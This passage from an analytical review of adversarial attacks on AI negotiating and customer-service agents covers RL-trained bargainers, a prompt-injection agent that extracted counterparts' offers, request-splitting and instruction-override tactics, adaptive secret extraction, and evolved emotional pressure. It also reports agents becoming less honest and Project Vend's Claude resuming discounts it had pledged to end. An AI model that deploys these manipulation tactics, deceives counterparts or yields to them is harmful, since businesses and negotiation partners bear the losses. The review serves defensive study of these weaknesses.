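When people judged the exchanges, the Bayesian search still did best, but supervised learning and few-shot prompting were equally successful, although supervised learning had appeared better. For every method, people agreed that fewer than 60% of the exchanges flagged by the classifier were offensive, and the classifier also missed many that people flagged. Small differences in success rates between automated attacks therefore mean little unless people check the results.

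*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that none of its human participants could get a reply with a toxicity probability above 0.5, and treats this as evidence for automated attacks. However, one of the paper's examples of automated success is a reply explaining that cats can't be friends with humans. The classifier gave it a toxicity probability of 0.987, though few people would call it toxic. Some of the automated attacker's lead may have come from classifier errors, which the participants had no reason to look for.

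The success rate also depends on the target, often more than on the attack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic with 38,961 recorded attacks, compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. Among models trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types of model showed no such trend. In tests by Lee and colleagues, random messages from the same pool drew offensive replies 35.5% of the time from Marv and 10.7% from Friend chat, although both chatbots were based on GPT-3.5.

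## Reinforcement-trained bargainers against language models

In a price negotiation, the agreed price provides the score, so no classifier is needed. In 2026 two research groups used such scores to train one language model to bargain against another whose weights stayed fixed, much as Cheng and colleagues had trained their attacker. Liu and colleagues studied whether a language model can learn to bargain, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied whether training for profit makes it less honest. Neither group calls its agent an attacker, but the fixed model in each study is effectively a target, and the results show how much it lost.

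### A buyer that practised on 802 products

Liu and colleagues made both the buyer and the seller from Qwen3-30B, a public language model with 30 billion weights. They trained the buyer on 802 real products and kept another 128 for testing. Both sides receive the list price, but only the buyer receives its budget and only the seller receives its cost. The two sides have six rounds to agree.

If B is the budget, C the cost and P the agreed price, the buyer's reward is

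R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When the budget is above the cost, the buyer's reward is its share of the surplus. The buyer gets 0 if the two sides fail to agree, and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required message format. The program also intercepts any reply in which the seller goes below its cost, so the buyer could learn to take the whole surplus but not to push the seller into a loss.

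They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of the method behind the 2019 attack. Instead of comparing each result with one average over all scenarios, GRPO plays the same scenario several times and compares those results with each other. In its standard form, dialogue i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The program then uses these weights much as the 2019 attack used its own. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight dialogues.

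The table shows results on the 128 test products, with four negotiations per product. The seller was again Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning setting was the best untrained buyer.

| Buyer | Reward | Deals closed | Share of surplus in closed deals | Budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 | 0.0% |
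| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 | 10.4% |

The trained buyer closed about as many deals as GPT-5.4 but took nearly twice as much of the surplus in each. The comparison with the untrained Qwen buyer exaggerates how much training improved bargaining, because the untrained buyer was also penalized for going over budget and breaking the required format. It closed 73% of deals at 24% of the surplus, which would have earned roughly 0.18 without the penalties, but they took away most of that.

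### Four phases of training

Liu and colleagues divide the 60 training iterations into four phases.

| Iterations | Opening offers | Deals and reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Drop sharply from close to the full budget | The buyer gets better prices and learns to stay within its budget |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | The seller keeps refusing, the deal rate falls to its lowest level and the reward stalls |
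| 20–30 | Rise slightly | The deal rate and the reward recover |
| 30–60 | Fall again | The deal rate holds at about 90% and the reward keeps rising |

The second phase shows that extreme opening offers aren't enough by themselves. In the last phase, the buyer made aggressive offers again without losing the deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the buyer persuading the seller to lower its price over longer conversations. This is plausible, but they didn't test the same offers with neutral messages, so the buyer may instead have learned when to concede. They are also inconsistent about conversation length, reporting in the main text that conversations grew longer in the last phase, but in the appendix that they settled at a lower level.

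One of their examples suggests that the numbers mattered a great deal. The buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, and the seller asked for $60. The buyer then revealed that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, saying it was short of money, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. They agreed on $30, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

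The same seller model, with the same cost, made a first counter-offer of $60 in one dialogue and $30 in the other. The buyer had hardly argued for its price by then, so its opening offer most likely explains the difference, although with only one pair of dialogues the difference could also be due to chance.

### Policy transfer to an unseen seller

A bargainer might do well against its training partner only because it has learned that partner's quirks. To check this, Liu and colleagues tested the trained buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller it had never faced in training. Using an agent on a new counterpart is called policy transfer.

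| Buyer | Reward against Qwen seller | Reward against GPT-5.4 seller | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 0.408 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.182 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 0.146 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.122 | 38% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 0.106 | 31% |

All the buyers earned less from GPT-5.4 than from the Qwen seller, so GPT-5.4 was evidently tougher. The trained buyer kept the largest fraction of its reward, which suggests that it had not mainly learned the Qwen seller's quirks. However, its deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while the high-reasoning GPT-5.4 buyer still reached a deal 91% of the time.

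Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share of the surplus in closed deals, but these can hardly be equal when a quarter of the negotiations fail. If 0.408 is the share in closed deals, the reward was only about 0.31. The same correction would lower the best untrained buyer's reward from 0.182 to about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

The buyer had no practice against GPT-5.4 and still got much better terms than the untrained models did. An attacker can therefore benefit from practicing privately on a public model, even if the deployed agent runs on a different company's model. This should concern companies that rely on limiting how often a stranger can negotiate with their agent.

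#### Why a strategy can transfer

In the 2019 experiment, reused sentences failed largely because they didn't fit the new item values. A buyer that instead follows a strategy, such as opening far below the list price and conceding slowly, can calculate each offer from the list price, its budget and the seller's last reply.

Such a strategy also depends on the new target reacting to offers in roughly the same way as the old one, and some evidence suggests that language models do. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers heavily influenced final deals and that sellers were more accommodating than buyers overall. This would help a buyer that opens low.

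Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a related weakness in five untrained models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the better-informed side got the smaller share of the surplus. The buyer took 58% to 70% when the seller knew both reservation prices and the buyer knew only its own and the range containing the seller's. When the buyer was better informed, it took 32% to 37%.

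The informed side did worse, although game theory predicts that it would do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this is because the informed side concedes towards the other side's extreme opening offer. They didn't vary the opening offers separately, so this explanation remains unproven. If they are right, an extreme opening offer should work against all five models.

### Harmful offers in bland messages

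Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller public model, as either a buyer or a seller, always against the untrained version of the same model. They used two training rules, GRPO and CISPO. In each update, GRPO stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by 20%, while CISPO keeps learning from every word.

During training, the learner knew its counterpart's reservation price, but the counterpart knew only a range containing the learner's. After training, the researchers also tested the agents in negotiations where neither side knew the other's reservation price. The table gives changes relative to the untrained model as fractions of the surplus, which is the distance between the two reservation prices. A price shift of −0.45 means that the agreed price fell by 45% of the surplus.

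| Trained agent | Price shift, limit known | Change in own gain, limit known | Price shift, limit unknown | Change in own gain, limit unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | +0.48 | −0.10 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | +0.49 | −0.28 |

Both trained buyers gained even without knowing the seller's limit, though less than half as much as when they knew it. The trained sellers raised prices whether or not they knew the buyer's limit, but when they didn't, they earned less than the untrained seller, presumably because they lost too many deals. A badly calibrated attacker can do serious harm without making a profit, since the untrained buyer's average gain still fell by 0.47 against the GRPO seller and 0.51 against the CISPO seller.

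#### Deals beyond the buyer's limit

The untrained buyer paid the highest prices to the CISPO seller when that seller knew the buyer's limit. On a scale where 0 is the seller's reservation price and 1 is the buyer's, the mean price was 1.025, slightly above the most the buyer should have accepted. The buyer's average gain fell from 0.631 to −0.029, and the deal rate dropped by 0.278.

The exact losses are uncertain because these figures are inconsistent. The two gains in any deal add up to 1, and a failed negotiation gives both sides 0, so the changes in the average gains should add up to the change in the deal rate, −0.28, but they add up to −0.48. A few extreme prices could also have raised the mean, since the researchers removed only those above five times the buyer's limit.

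In any deal above its limit, the buyer must itself have offered more than that limit, because the price is the midpoint of the two offers and a deal requires the buyer's offer to be at least as high as the seller's. A check that blocked such offers would have prevented all of these deals, whatever the seller wrote. Liu and colleagues had a similar safeguard for their seller, so their experiment couldn't produce the same failure.

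#### What the honesty scores measure

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how truthful each agent was about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even against its own interest). When the agents knew the other side's limit, the scores fell by about 0.35 for the trained buyers, 0.44 for the GRPO seller and 0.72 for the CISPO seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, the sellers' scores fell more, by 0.74 and 0.85 respectively.

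Training hardly changed the messages themselves. The researchers' example is a sale of 5 kilograms of salt, in which the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The trained model had learned to play both roles against itself. The seller opened with a polite message about finding a fair price both before and after training, but its asking price rose from $5.50 to $7.00. The agreed price rose from $5.84 to $6.50, which was above the buyer's limit.

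The judge lowered the seller's honesty score from 2 to 0 in this example, although the seller's opening messages were almost equally bland. The score may therefore reflect aggressive prices as well as false statements. A filter for threats, lies or strange wording would probably miss this attack, so developers also need to monitor the offers their own agents make and accept.

### Auditing the access

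Both studies fit the definition of a black-box attack, because the learner improves using only conversations and their results. But in both, the learner practices against a copy of its own base model, which gives it the same advantage that the 2019 attacker probably had. The GPT-5.4 test largely removes this advantage for Liu and colleagues' buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested their trained agents only against the original model or another trained copy.

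Both groups calculate the reward by dividing the learner's gain by the surplus, which depends on the other side's reservation price. An outsider doesn't know that price, but this matters less than it appears to. The next table shows the calculation for four imaginary negotiations over the cologne, where the surplus is $32.76.

| Agreed price | Buyer's gain | Share of surplus | GRPO weight | Rank |
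|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $26 | 0.79 | 1.41 | 4 |
| $40 | $16 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 3 |
| $50 | $6 | 0.18 | −0.61 | 2 |
| No deal | $0 | 0 | −1.21 | 1 |

The last two columns are the same whether the program starts from the gains in dollars or from the shares of the surplus. All four negotiations have the same surplus, so dividing the gains by it doesn't change their order. It also divides r̄ and σ by the same number as the gains, and that number cancels out in the GRPO formula.

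Miceli-Barone and colleagues replace each reward with its rank among 16 dialogues that share the same reservation prices. Their learner could therefore have received the same training signal from the agreed price and its own limit alone. Without the ranking, the trained buyers still lowered the price by 0.37 and 0.40 of the surplus.

Dividing by the surplus does matter if the program compares different products, or if it subtracts the group average without dividing by σ. With rewards measured in dollars, saving 10% of the list price on a $470 Christmas tree would then count almost seven times as much as saving 10% on the $70 cologne. Liu and colleagues don't publish their exact formula, so whether this applies to their training is unclear. An outsider could avoid the problem by dividing by the list price instead, which both sides know.

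Penalties are another complication, because a penalty of −1 is large compared with a share of the surplus but trivial compared with a gain of $26. An outsider working in dollars would have to choose a suitable penalty. An outsider who ranks the dialogues instead only has to put the penalised one last.

The 2019 reward, the attacker's gain minus the target's, is harder to replace in a price game. The buyer can rank completed deals by price, since a lower price is always better for it. But a failed negotiation scores 0, which is better than any deal that gives the buyer less than half the surplus. To rank failed negotiations against completed deals, the buyer would have to know the midpoint between its own price limit and the seller's. A buyer rewarded only for its own gain avoids this problem, because any profitable deal is better than no deal.

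Ranking requires repeated negotiations with the same hidden limits. A simulator can provide them, and an outsider might approximate them if a company keeps its limits for a product unchanged. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, however, the learner also saw the other side's reservation price before making its first offer, which is a much larger advantage than the division in the reward. The results in the columns for an unknown limit are closer to what an outsider could achieve, although those agents had also seen the limit during training.

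#### Dialogues and computing time

Liu and colleagues ran 512 negotiations in each of 60 iterations, for a total of 30,720. This is more than three times the probable total for the 2019 attack. They don't report the computing time.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 1,024 negotiations per training step. Each training run took up to 24 hours on eight Nvidia GH200 processors, or 192 processor-hours. They estimate that all their training, including discarded runs, took about 3,000 processor-hours.

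### Newer bargainers with less help

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) gave their learner much less private information. They trained four sellers based on Google's Gemma 4, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective weights, against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. An outsider could calculate the whole reward, which depends only on the seller's own valuation of the contract, with penalties for failed, malformed or overlong negotiations.

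Each contract has 7 to 10 terms, so the two sides can trade concessions as well as compete over price. Each training step used 128 negotiations, and the longest runs used 13,312 in total. The researchers then tested the sellers against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

On a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's best possible contract, training raised scores by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the learning rate increased the smaller models' gains, to 0.089 for the one with 4.5 billion weights. These gains are modest compared with those in the price game. The studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the reduced access, the more complicated contracts or the stronger opponents are responsible.

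As in the item game, one side's gain didn't always come from the other. At the lower learning rate, the buyer's loss was 88% and 93% of the seller's gain for the two largest models. At the higher rate, it was about half, because the contracts became more valuable to the two sides combined. With 4.5 billion weights and the lower learning rate, the seller gained while the buyer's average result didn't change. A developer has to measure the target's result directly, because the attacker's score can rise without harming the target.

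#### When a policy fits only its practice partners

Another version of the smallest seller, trained at ten times the lower learning rate, is closer to an attack on particular models. Its average score rose by 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other versions of this seller, that gap was between 0.032 and 0.079. If the untrained seller's gap was also in that range, training raised the score by about 0.10 to 0.12 against Terra and barely changed it against Claude.

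The seller practiced against two GPT models, so it may have learned something specific to that family. Tabacof and Joglekar tested only one buyer from each family, so they can't rule out that Terra was just an easier buyer for this policy. A developer who tested the seller only against GPT models would have overestimated how well the policy transfers. The seller's writing also deteriorated, with fragments of its formal offers appearing in 91.6% of its messages. A filter could easily catch these messages, unlike the bland ones in the salt example.

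#### The trained buyer becomes the target

A later experiment with the 30-billion-parameter buyer shows that being good at bargaining doesn't make an agent robust. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze that buyer's weights and trained a seller against three copies of it with different budgets. The seller could send only a limited number of messages, so it also had to work out which buyer was worth pursuing.

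The seller's reward was the agreed price minus its cost, divided by the list price minus its cost. The seller knew all three numbers, so the reward didn't depend on the buyer's budget. Over 72 training steps, the seller's share of the range between cost and list price in completed deals rose from about 0.07 to 0.68. The same buyer that had exploited untrained sellers now paid much higher prices.

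Part of the increase came from the seller's choice of buyer. By the end, 97% of its deals were with the buyer with the largest budget, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.68 overstates how much more it gained from any one buyer. The seller also learned in a different order from the buyer in the earlier experiment. It first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals, and only after about 30 steps to raise its prices substantially. The four phases of the buyer's training are therefore not a general pattern for trained bargainers.

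Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce a tougher bargainer. According to Tabacof and Joglekar, the reinforcement stage in Bergemann and colleagues' experiments restored the deal rate but reduced the surplus the agents won. Unlike these groups, Wang, Politi and colleagues explicitly trained their profit-seeking agents as adversaries.

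## Attacks that are written or searched for instead of learned

Training a model to attack takes thousands of negotiations and, if it is a large language model, a lot of computing time. An attacker can avoid most of this by using an existing language model and changing only its instructions.

A person can write a tactic in advance, either as messages to send or as instructions for an agent. In adaptive prompting, a language model reads the target's latest reply and writes a new attempt. In evolutionary search, a program tries a batch of strategies, keeps those that scored best, and recombines and randomly alters them to make the next batch. All three can be black-box attacks, since the attacker needs only conversations and their outcomes.

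| Route | Feedback needed | Dialogues needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tactic | None, although practice helps | None before first use | An idea that works on the target |
| Adaptive prompting | The target's replies, and usually some sign of success | A few to a few dozen attempts | Little, once the software exists |
| Evolutionary search | A score for every negotiation | A hundred or more | Programming, and a good choice of what to vary |

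### A competition between written instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports on a competition led by MIT researchers in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The 254 agents in the preliminary round bargained over a used table. The 197 in the final bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so lasting differences between them came from the instructions.

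Inject+Voss, one of the agents that claimed the most value, used prompt injection, sending text that a language model obeys as an instruction even though it comes from the other party. The agent induced its counterparts to reveal offers they had not yet made, then resisted any proposal that was worse for it than those. The attack required no access to the counterparts beyond the conversation. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that language models are designed to follow instructions, whereas people would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate.

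The tactic also gives a black-box attacker information it normally lacks. The 2019 attacker received the target's private values at least indirectly, through the simulator's reward, while Inject+Voss got similar information by asking the target.

After every negotiation, each agent rated the fairness, the relationship, the process and the outcome. Inject+Voss's counterparts gave it very low ratings, which put it in the bottom 12th percentile. The final ranking combined these ratings with the value claimed, so the agent did not win the competition. The same model that gave away its position could still rate the negotiation as bad when asked later. A developer could use such a rating as an alarm, though only after the deal.

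#### What failed deals cost

Whether an aggressive tactic raises an agent's average gain depends on how many deals fall through because of it. In the chair negotiation, the average agent reached a deal in 68% of its negotiations and gained $27.64 per negotiation, counting failures as zero, or about $41 per completed deal. Since the two sides' gains add up to the surplus, the surplus must have been about $81.

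The agent with the lowest deal rate reached a deal in only 40% of its negotiations. It would have needed to gain $69 per deal, or 85% of the surplus, to match the average agent, which claimed 34% of the surplus per negotiation. The agent that claimed the most value averaged $49.13 per negotiation, about 60% of the surplus. No agent reached a deal in more than 86% of its negotiations, so this one must have averaged at least $57 per deal.

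MIT Sloan describes an agent whose author had told it to be ruthless and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Inject+Voss ranked near the top under the same scoring, so it gained more from better terms than it lost from any deals that fell through.

#### Why warm agents did well

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Warm agents reached significantly more deals in both the price and the contract negotiations. In the contract negotiations, they also earned more points overall, but fewer per completed deal. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals.

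The scoring helps explain this. A failed contract negotiation earned each side 500 points. In the rental negotiation, agents closed 63% of their deals and averaged 1,900 points, which implies about 2,720 points per completed deal. An agent that raised its deal rate to 73% could accept 300 points less in every deal and still match that average.

Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The winning agent prepared carefully before each negotiation and received high ratings from its counterparts. Walsh also reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautioned that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating anyway.

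The 157 participants who entered both rounds nevertheless made their agents less warm and more dominant after the first results came in. A company that tests its agent only against ruthless opponents may therefore be testing against the tactics people expect to work. A friendly opponent that keeps the conversation going and still presses for concessions may cost the company more.

### Customers who ask for too much

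A customer can try to talk a customer-service agent into a refund or an upgrade that company policy forbids. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 such attempts across ten kinds of business and sent them to five language models acting as service agents. Separate instances of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the customer, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

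| Target | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in this respect. The intervals for DeepSeek and GPT-5 overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Both judges were also targets, which means they scored their own replies.

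Success rates varied more by type of business than by model. Attempts succeeded 56% of the time against the airline agent and 28% against the hotel agent, but only 2% to 6% in housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. If each business had ten scripts, the airline accounts for over a third of all successes. Each business had its own scenario, so the airline's high rate may be due to that agent's instructions rather than to airlines in general.

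Zhang also compared five families of tactics. Splitting a request into parts that looked harmless separately was the most successful, at 26.2%, and openly telling the agent to disregard its instructions was the least, at 10.2%. Since the attempts came from a fixed list, an attacker could copy the best ones without any skill.

These rates don't measure financial losses. The agents had no tools to issue refunds, and Zhang scored only the first reply. A real agent might have corrected itself in the next message, or a persistent customer might have succeeded after an initial refusal.

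#### A shop that gave away its stock

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports real losses first-hand. For about a month, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers. Staff talked the model into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away. After one employee questioned the discounts, it announced it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

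The customers could see only the chat and the shop's prices, which makes this a black-box attack in practice, although many of them were probably just having fun. Some of the losses didn't come from persuasion, because the agent also quoted prices without checking and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The experiment had no comparison group of customers who simply paid the asking price, so it can't separate the two causes.

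### Adapting from reply to reply

Testing with a fixed list of attempts underestimates the threat from an attacker who learns from refusals. To measure by how much, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, wrote 21 office tasks in which the target processes text supplied by the attacker, such as a support ticket or an author's reply to reviewers. The attacker wins if the target breaks a specific rule, for example by revealing a protected password or giving a vendor an undeserved score.

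The attacker was a language model with up to 15 attempts. After each failure, it received the target's reply and the scorer's feedback and wrote a new attack. The target had no memory of earlier attempts. Three models each served as both attacker and target, with five battles for each task and pairing, or 945 in total.

| Target | Attacker successful on first attempt | Attacker successful within 15 attempts |
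|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have seemed almost perfectly secure if testing had stopped after the first attempt. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so even the higher figures depend on when Jain and colleagues stopped.

More attempts would help an attacker even if it learned nothing from them. As a control, three of the tasks were also run with an attacker that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see its earlier messages or the replies. It won none of 36 battles, while the attacker that could see this history won 13, so success on these tasks depended on the history.

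An outside attacker would see the replies but perhaps not the scorer's feedback. That feedback matters less in a price negotiation, because the attacker can tell from each counter-offer whether its last message helped.

#### When the target remembers

Jain and colleagues also tested targets that kept the whole conversation in memory. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5% (17 of 54). When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate fell further, to 14.8%.

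A negotiating agent remembers the current negotiation but may keep no record of earlier ones with the same supplier, who could then try a different approach each time without arousing suspicion. Keeping such a record might remove this advantage, although the experiment tested memory only within a single conversation.

#### Different models, different weaknesses

Attack success rates varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average rate but was the worst at keeping a secret in its instructions. In a larger follow-up, attackers got the secret from it in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini was the most easily fooled by claims of authority, losing 26 of 60 battles on a task where the other two models lost one between them.

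For a company choosing a model to negotiate on its behalf, the secret-keeping task is probably more relevant than the average, because a price limit is also a secret in the agent's instructions. An attacker who learns the limit can hold out for exactly that price. A target that refuses to reveal a secret may still leak it. In one battle, Opus refused a direct request for the password and then included it in a technical explanation.

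#### One added paragraph

Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to trust the original task description over later text that contradicted it. They call this a provenance paragraph because it makes the target consider where text came from. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The figures below for the last task were calculated by subtraction.

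| Kind of task | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of authority (two tasks) | 23 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Instructions hidden in the material (two tasks) | 36 of 90 | 24 of 90 |
| Keeping a secret (one task) | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Remaining task | 33 of 45 | 28 of 45 |

More than half of the improvement came from the two tasks involving false authority. The paragraph had no effect on secret-keeping, which is unsurprising because a target can reveal a password without believing anything false. It probably wouldn't help against a partner that gets an agent to disclose its price limit either.

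The paragraph would also need rewording for a negotiation, where later messages often contradict earlier ones for good reason. An agent that always preferred the original terms couldn't accept a better offer. The agent would instead have to treat the company's instructions as fixed and the partner's proposals as open to change.

#### Reusing an attack that worked

An attacker can reuse messages that someone else has already adapted to a target. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful battles three times against each of three models. The messages succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, but in only 11.8% against the other two.

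The replayed recordings did far better than the transferred sentences in the 2019 experiment. They were replayed on the same tasks, against targets with no previous conversation, so they still fitted the situation, unlike many of the reused negotiation sentences. Even so, a third of the replays against the original model failed, so an attack that works once won't necessarily work again.

Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Recordings that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while recordings that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who practises on a private model would apparently do better with one that is hard to beat.

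The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful messages as the best one alone. This is only weak evidence that a tester should use several models, because the three together also had three times as many battles. The best attacker might have found more than all three did if it had been used in every battle. The method also counted messages as different unless they were identical. Every successful battle produced a different message, so the combined count is the number of wins.

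The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In a public contest that Jain and colleagues organized, every team used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote its own instructions and code for attacking or defending. Success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending entries and by 23.3 between attacking ones. A result reported for "GPT-5.4" or "Gemini" therefore applies to that model in one particular setup.

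### Evolving a sequence of emotions

A search for ways to exploit a negotiator has to vary a strategy instead of the single messages that Lee and colleagues varied in their search for test questions. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the buyer's emotional tone.

The buyer has seven possible emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutrality. Its strategy is mainly a 7 × 7 table of probabilities, where entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that emotion j follows emotion i. Before each message, the program draws the next emotion from the table and instructs the language model to feel it. The model then writes the message and makes the offer. The search changes the 49 probabilities and the randomness of the model's wording, but not the model's weights.

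The program starts with 20 random strategies and tries each in a negotiation. A failed negotiation earns 0, and a deal earns

R = α b / (1 + log e),

where b is the buyer's savings as a fraction of the largest possible savings, e is the number of rounds, and α is a constant. Speed counts for a good deal. With α at 1 and natural logarithms, saving 40% in 6 rounds earns 0.143, and saving 50% in 10 rounds earns only slightly more, 0.151.

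The program keeps the best quarter of the strategies unchanged. It builds the others by joining part of one successful emotion sequence to part of another and sometimes replacing an emotion at random. It then counts how often one emotion follows another in the new sequences and moves the probabilities 30% of the way towards those frequencies. After five generations, it selects the best strategy. If each strategy is used in one negotiation per generation, the search takes 100 negotiations for each product.

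The largest possible savings are the asking price minus the seller's cost, but an outsider doesn't know the seller's cost. As in the price games, an outsider could divide the savings by the asking price instead, and the ranking for a single product would stay the same.

#### Results and missing comparisons

Long and colleagues tested the method on 20 products, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers in all nine combinations. They compared it with buyers that had no emotional instructions and with buyers that kept to one emotion. The evolved buyers saved the most in all nine combinations, closed nearly every deal and needed fewer rounds.

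Separate tests show how the results improved during the search.

| Generations | Savings | Deals closed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first three generations, and running the search for ten generations instead of five made no clear difference. About a hundred negotiations may therefore be enough for a search this simple, far fewer than the thousands that reinforcement learning used.

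The buyers with one fixed emotion often did better than neutral buyers, especially when the emotion was negative. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers hardly reacted to any fixed emotion. Negative emotions also caused more negotiations to fail, and positive ones helped to close deals. Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same trade-off with other models and a different method.

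Long and colleagues tested each strategy on the same seller they had evolved it against. The results therefore show that the search can find a weakness in a known opponent, but not that the strategy would work on another one. The study also didn't include a buyer that changed emotions at random throughout, so it can't show whether the order of the emotions matters or only their variety.

The printed dialogues raise doubts about how well the buyers followed the negotiations. In one, the buyer says it can't afford a $120 chandelier and offers $92, then in the same message writes a $96 counter-offer on the seller's behalf and accepts it. The seller replies that it accepts $100, and the buyer agrees. In another, the buyer gives away $50 on a car in the same way. A buyer that noticed these changes in price would have paid less with the same emotional tactics.

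Long and colleagues also write that their method taught the sellers to deceive, for example by inventing other interested customers. This can't be right as stated, because the search changed only the buyers. The sellers had no emotional instructions, so any false claims they made came from the original models or the sellers' ordinary instructions.

### Comparison with learned attacks

The chair negotiation comes closest to allowing a comparison between written and learned attacks. Agents using the best written instructions won about 60% of the surplus, while Liu and colleagues' reinforcement-trained buyer won 76.6% in a different price game, with failed deals counting as zero in both. The gap could be due to the opponents, since the agents with written instructions negotiated against GPT-4o-mini and the trained buyer against Qwen3-30B. It could also have arisen because people in the competition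 had to write instructions for both roles and for contracts, and the judges rewarded them for pleasing their counterparts.

EvoEmo's savings are not a share of the surplus, although they look like one. Long and colleagues define savings in two ways. The table shows what 41.7% would mean under each definition in the earlier cologne example, where the asking price was $70, the seller's cost was $23.24 and the buyer's limit was $56.

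| Meaning of 41.7% savings | Price paid | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap between asking price and cost | $50.50 | 17% |
| Reduction from the asking price | $40.81 | 46% |

The two percentages can't be ranked against each other because the products and sellers were different, so they don't show that evolution is weaker than training.

The customer-service and office tasks share no scale with negotiation, so an attacker that breaks a rule in 16.8% of battles can't be ranked against one that leads by 2.32 points. Comparison is also difficult because the office attacker had 15 attempts, while Liu and colleagues' buyer trained on 30,720 negotiations. If all these methods had the same number of dialogues with one target, the written tactic would very likely lead at first, because it needs no practice. It is still unknown how many dialogues the other methods would need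 to overtake it.

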